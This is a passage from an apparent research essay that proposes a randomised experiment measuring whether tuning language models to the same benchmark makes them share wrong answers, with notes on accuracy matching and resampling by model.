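None of these five studies isolates the effect of optimising models for shared benchmarks. The relation between accuracy and shared errors is consistent with such an effect, but the example with ten traps produces the same relation without any tuning. Forecasting and estimation questions are further from the usual benchmarks, but testing models on them doesn't show which earlier targets, if any, caused their errors.

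### An experiment on shared benchmarks

Researchers could test the effect of shared benchmarks directly by controlling what each model is tuned to. They would start with several base models trained on different, documented collections of text, make many copies of each, and randomly assign the copies to two groups. In one group, they would train and select every copy for the same benchmark. In the other, they would put the same effort into each copy but divide the copies among several benchmarks.

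All the copies would then answer new questions that resembled none of the benchmarks, with a key that experts had checked. The researchers would compare pairs of copies from different base models and calculate

$$\Delta = A_{\text{same}} - A_{\text{different}}$$

where each $A$ is how often two copies give the same answer when both are wrong, among pairs tuned to the same benchmark or to different ones. Both kinds of pair would face the same questions, so tempting options and faulty keys would affect them about equally. The researchers would need to compare pairs of similar accuracy, since better models can share more errors simply because fewer ordinary mistakes remain. They should also count how often both copies fail on the same question, which $A$ leaves out.

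If $\Delta$ were clearly above zero, tuning to a shared benchmark would be a cause of shared errors. If it were close to zero in a large experiment, shared training text or the questions themselves would become more likely explanations. The researchers could then vary the training text, and train some copies on another model's answers, while keeping the benchmark the same.

The experiment would need many models, not just many pairs. The 38 models in Tieman and Markou's comparison form 703 pairs, but each model appears in 37 of them, so one unusual model can affect many results. Tieman and Markou therefore calculated their uncertainty by resampling models rather than pairs.

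A smaller version could build on work by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who gave 56 base models the same practice for MMLU and, separately, the same practice for GSM8K. Researchers could give both sets of trained models a third, unrelated test and check whether two models with the same kind of practice share more wrong answers than two with different kinds. This would measure the effect of practice, but measuring the effect of choosing among candidates by score would need a separate trial.
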